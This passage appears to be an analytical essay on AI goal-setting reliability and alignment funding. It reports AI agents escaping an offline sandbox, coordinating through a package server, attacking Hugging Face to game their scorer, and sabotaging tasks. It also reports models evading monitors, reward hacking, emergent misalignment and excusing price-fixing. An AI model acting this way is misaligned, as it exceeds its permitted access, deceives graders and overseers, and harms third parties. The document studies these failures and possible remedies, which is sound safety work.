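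The Hugging Face attack mentioned earlier involved many more agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents exploited a server that supplied software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

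Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it. The scorer was simpler than they assumed, and the attack did not raise their scores. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A few others refused to take part.

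OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of its latest models' training, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

The models in the two cases failed different parts of the definition of reliable goal-setting. The Claude models pursued the exercise they were given, but without the limits their developer would have wanted. Many of the OpenAI agents also took on goals from one another. Both companies had removed some of their usual safeguards for the tests, so the incidents exaggerate the danger to an ordinary customer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a thief could run a stolen copy without those instructions and software.

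### Narrow training, broad effects

Developers can also change a model's behaviour far more than they meant to. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then told some users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and even on data that looks harmless.

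*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model in the original experiment gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of person who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

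The size of the effect is disputed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had suggested that a little retraining quickly restores good behaviour, but most of that recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Both the effect and retraining as a remedy may therefore be less robust than researchers thought.

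Blocking one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning looks like a better remedy. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that this cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Domingues and colleagues are more cautious about the remedies they review, which mostly reduce misalignment without eliminating it. Some only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

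### Signs of improvement

Newer models do better. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another measure, of how often models tried to leave their restricted environment, the rate fell from 59 per cent for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real use because the tester was an AI system that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.

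Part of the improvement probably came from a method Anthropic already had. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, but now considers that decision a mistake.

AI can also help find fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

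Punishing a model whenever a monitor detects cheating during training can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, then deleted those weights. This removed even some cheating that the monitor hadn't detected, though so far only in small models.

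Goal-setting could therefore improve quickly where people can measure its faults. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests, but Anthropic hadn't been closely tracking biased reasoning before the break-ins.

### Why reliability needs proof

Tests can miss goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI gives the example of a program that was supposed to recognise disease in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever its grader rewards, and then behave differently when there are signs that it isn't being graded.

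Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that ran the model a million times a day would see about 3,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, so running more of its old tests wouldn't have helped.

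Monitoring has similar gaps. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Guest and colleagues call the resulting danger a "false sense of security". A technique may work well on today's models but fail on more capable ones, and some companies may do research mainly to look safe. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was blatantly misaligned when it appeared in 2023. Microsoft could probably have made it behave better with existing techniques. Guest and colleagues suggest the failure may have been useful because it alerted people to the problem without doing much harm.

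If a government felt falsely secure and cut alignment research too early, teams would break up, and rebuilding them after the next failure might take years. Continuing the research for a year or two after it had succeeded would also be a mistake, since work on preventing misuse would get less money in the meantime, but that mistake would be easier to correct.

Outside reviews can help a government decide when to shift funding, if the reviewers have enough access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has given their organisation, METR, much more to work with in investigating the break-ins, including wide access to transcripts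 and employees for at least eight weeks. A finding of reliability would be much more convincing if it came from an investigation with that kind of access.

### Work that would outlast success

#### Verifying a model's goals

A developer that could set an AI's goals reliably would still have to convince customers, regulators and rival governments that it had set the goals it claimed. Researchers would therefore still need ways to check for hidden loyalties and other undeclared goals.

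Current methods are weak. Investigators can read a model's written reasoning, but it may be incomplete. They can also ask the model questions, but its answers depend on the wording. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally and in 27 per cent when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note. Other tools turn a model's internal activity into sentences, but these are sometimes false.

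#### Resisting manipulation

A model could have exactly the goal its developer chose and still be wrong about who speaks for the developer. The agent that obeyed the word "GO" treated a stranger's message as permission. OpenAI is building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. People would keep inventing new ways to trick models, so this work, like software security, would never be completely finished.

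#### Keeping goals stable

Developers keep training their models after release, and businesses fine-tune them. Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow change can have broad effects, so a model whose goals were right at release might need checking again after an update. Protecting a model's goals from accidental changes looks more achievable than protecting a published model from someone who deliberately retrains it.

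#### Choosing the goals

Someone also has to decide what the model should do when its goals conflict. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 was partly a choice between caution and convenience. In a business simulation, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, made excuses for fixing prices, which it had previously called unethical. A perfectly obedient model might fix prices without making excuses if its owner wanted it to and the developer's rules allowed it.

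The capture-the-flag exercises show how easily people leave important limits out of instructions. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably didn't want the model to attack strangers, but didn't say so. Developers would need to write more complete instructions, or train models to ask when an important limit is missing. Users dislike unnecessary questions, and the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released had learned to avoid them, so this training would have to encourage important questions without encouraging needless ones.

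#### Managing many systems at once

The OpenAI agents divided up work and recruited volunteers, and some volunteers sabotaged their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones a single agent probably could not have. Reliable agents would have stuck to their own tasks.

Obedient agents with different owners could still cause problems together. Two shops might each tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agents might find that both shops earn more if neither cuts prices. Neither owner would have asked for collusion, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal it. Researchers would have to test groups of agents, and companies would need rules about which agents may communicate and whose instructions they should follow.

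### Who should get the methods?

Publishing a better way to set goals would help careless developers avoid accidents, but it would also help malicious ones. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who are building safeguards, perhaps through government AI safety institutes. They proposed this for findings that could also speed up the development of dangerous abilities, but the idea could be extended to findings that could help misusers. They expect restricted sharing to be unsuitable in many cases, because secrecy makes a finding harder to check and improve.

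The earlier example with 20 parties, one of them malicious, gives a rough test. Suppose a new method raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.99. Each well-meaning party that adopts it prevents about 0.01 expected catastrophes, while the malicious party, if it adopts the method, adds about 0.04. One malicious user cancels the benefit of four well-meaning ones. If the only choice is between publishing the method and telling nobody, publishing is much better, because 19 of the 20 parties are well-meaning.

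Sharing the method only with a trusted group could be better still if the group is large. If it included 16 of the 19 well-meaning parties, publication would reach only three more and the malicious one, so keeping the method within the group would be better. If it included only 12, publication would reach seven more and would be worth the risk.

Restricted sharing has several practical problems. Careless developers have the most to gain from the method and are the least likely to be in a trusted group. Secrets also leak, and a trusted member may have bad intentions or develop them later. Fewer people would notice mistakes, too. Rao and colleagues, for example, were able to re-examine emergent misalignment because the earlier work was public.

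The case for secrecy also depends on the finding. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, and this seems unlikely to help a dictator control an AI system. The research on emergent misalignment is more ambiguous, because adding the internal pattern found in misaligned models to a normal model makes it misbehave, though a model that misbehaves in many ways is of little use to someone who wants obedience.

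If a method let anyone with a model's weights give the model a lasting goal of their choice, it would make sense to delay publishing it and meanwhile offer it to every developer of a powerful model who protects the weights properly, including developers with a poor safety record.

### Splitting a budget under uncertainty

A funder can't be sure whether goal-setting is reliable, but can estimate the chance that it is. Suppose the funder divides a budget between three measures from the earlier example: alignment research that halves the remaining unreliability, weight security with an even chance of keeping out the malicious party, and resilience that halves the chance of a successful attack. Suppose also that each doubling of a measure's budget prevents the number of expected catastrophes shown below. The best split is then proportional to the expected number of catastrophes each measure prevents,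 averaged over the possibilities that goal-setting is reliable and that it isn't, weighted by their chances.

| Measure | Prevented if goal-setting is unreliable | Prevented if it is reliable | Budget share at a 30% chance of reliability | Budget share at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.075 | 0.0015 | 44% | 15% |
| Weight security | 0.030 | 0.050 | 30% | 43% |
| Resilience | 0.025 | 0.050 | 27% | 42% |

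(The shares are rounded.)

If there is an 80 per cent chance that AI goal-setting is reliable, alignment research still gets 15 per cent of the budget, because there is a one-in-five chance that most of the accidents are still to come. A funder who treated 80 per cent as certainty would give it only about 1.5 per cent. If an accident did ten times as much harm as an attack, alignment research would get about two-thirds of the budget at the same 80 per cent chance.

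The numbers are invented, and the 2026 incidents suggest that the chance is well below 30 per cent for today's methods. But the table shows why weight security deserves early funding, since it gets at least 30 per cent of the budget in both cases. It keeps thieves from getting a dangerous model that they might run recklessly if goal-setting is unreliable, or an obedient model that they might use for an attack if goal-setting is reliable.

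RAND also warned that the strongest weight security takes years to build, and OpenAI says that making its research systems more secure has already caused significant costs and delays. Suppose the necessary hardware takes four years to build and researchers need three years to find out whether goal-setting is reliable. A developer that waits for the answer before building will be protected in seven years instead of four. Waiting gains it almost nothing, because it would want the hardware whatever the answer was, and the same is true of broad vaccines.

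Large cuts to alignment research should wait until it is clear whether AI goal-setting is reliable. A funder could move money out of alignment gradually as outside investigators examined new models in unfamiliar situations, and move it back if they found another serious failure. In the meantime, some alignment researchers could shift to work that would be useful either way, such as verifying goals and testing groups of agents.
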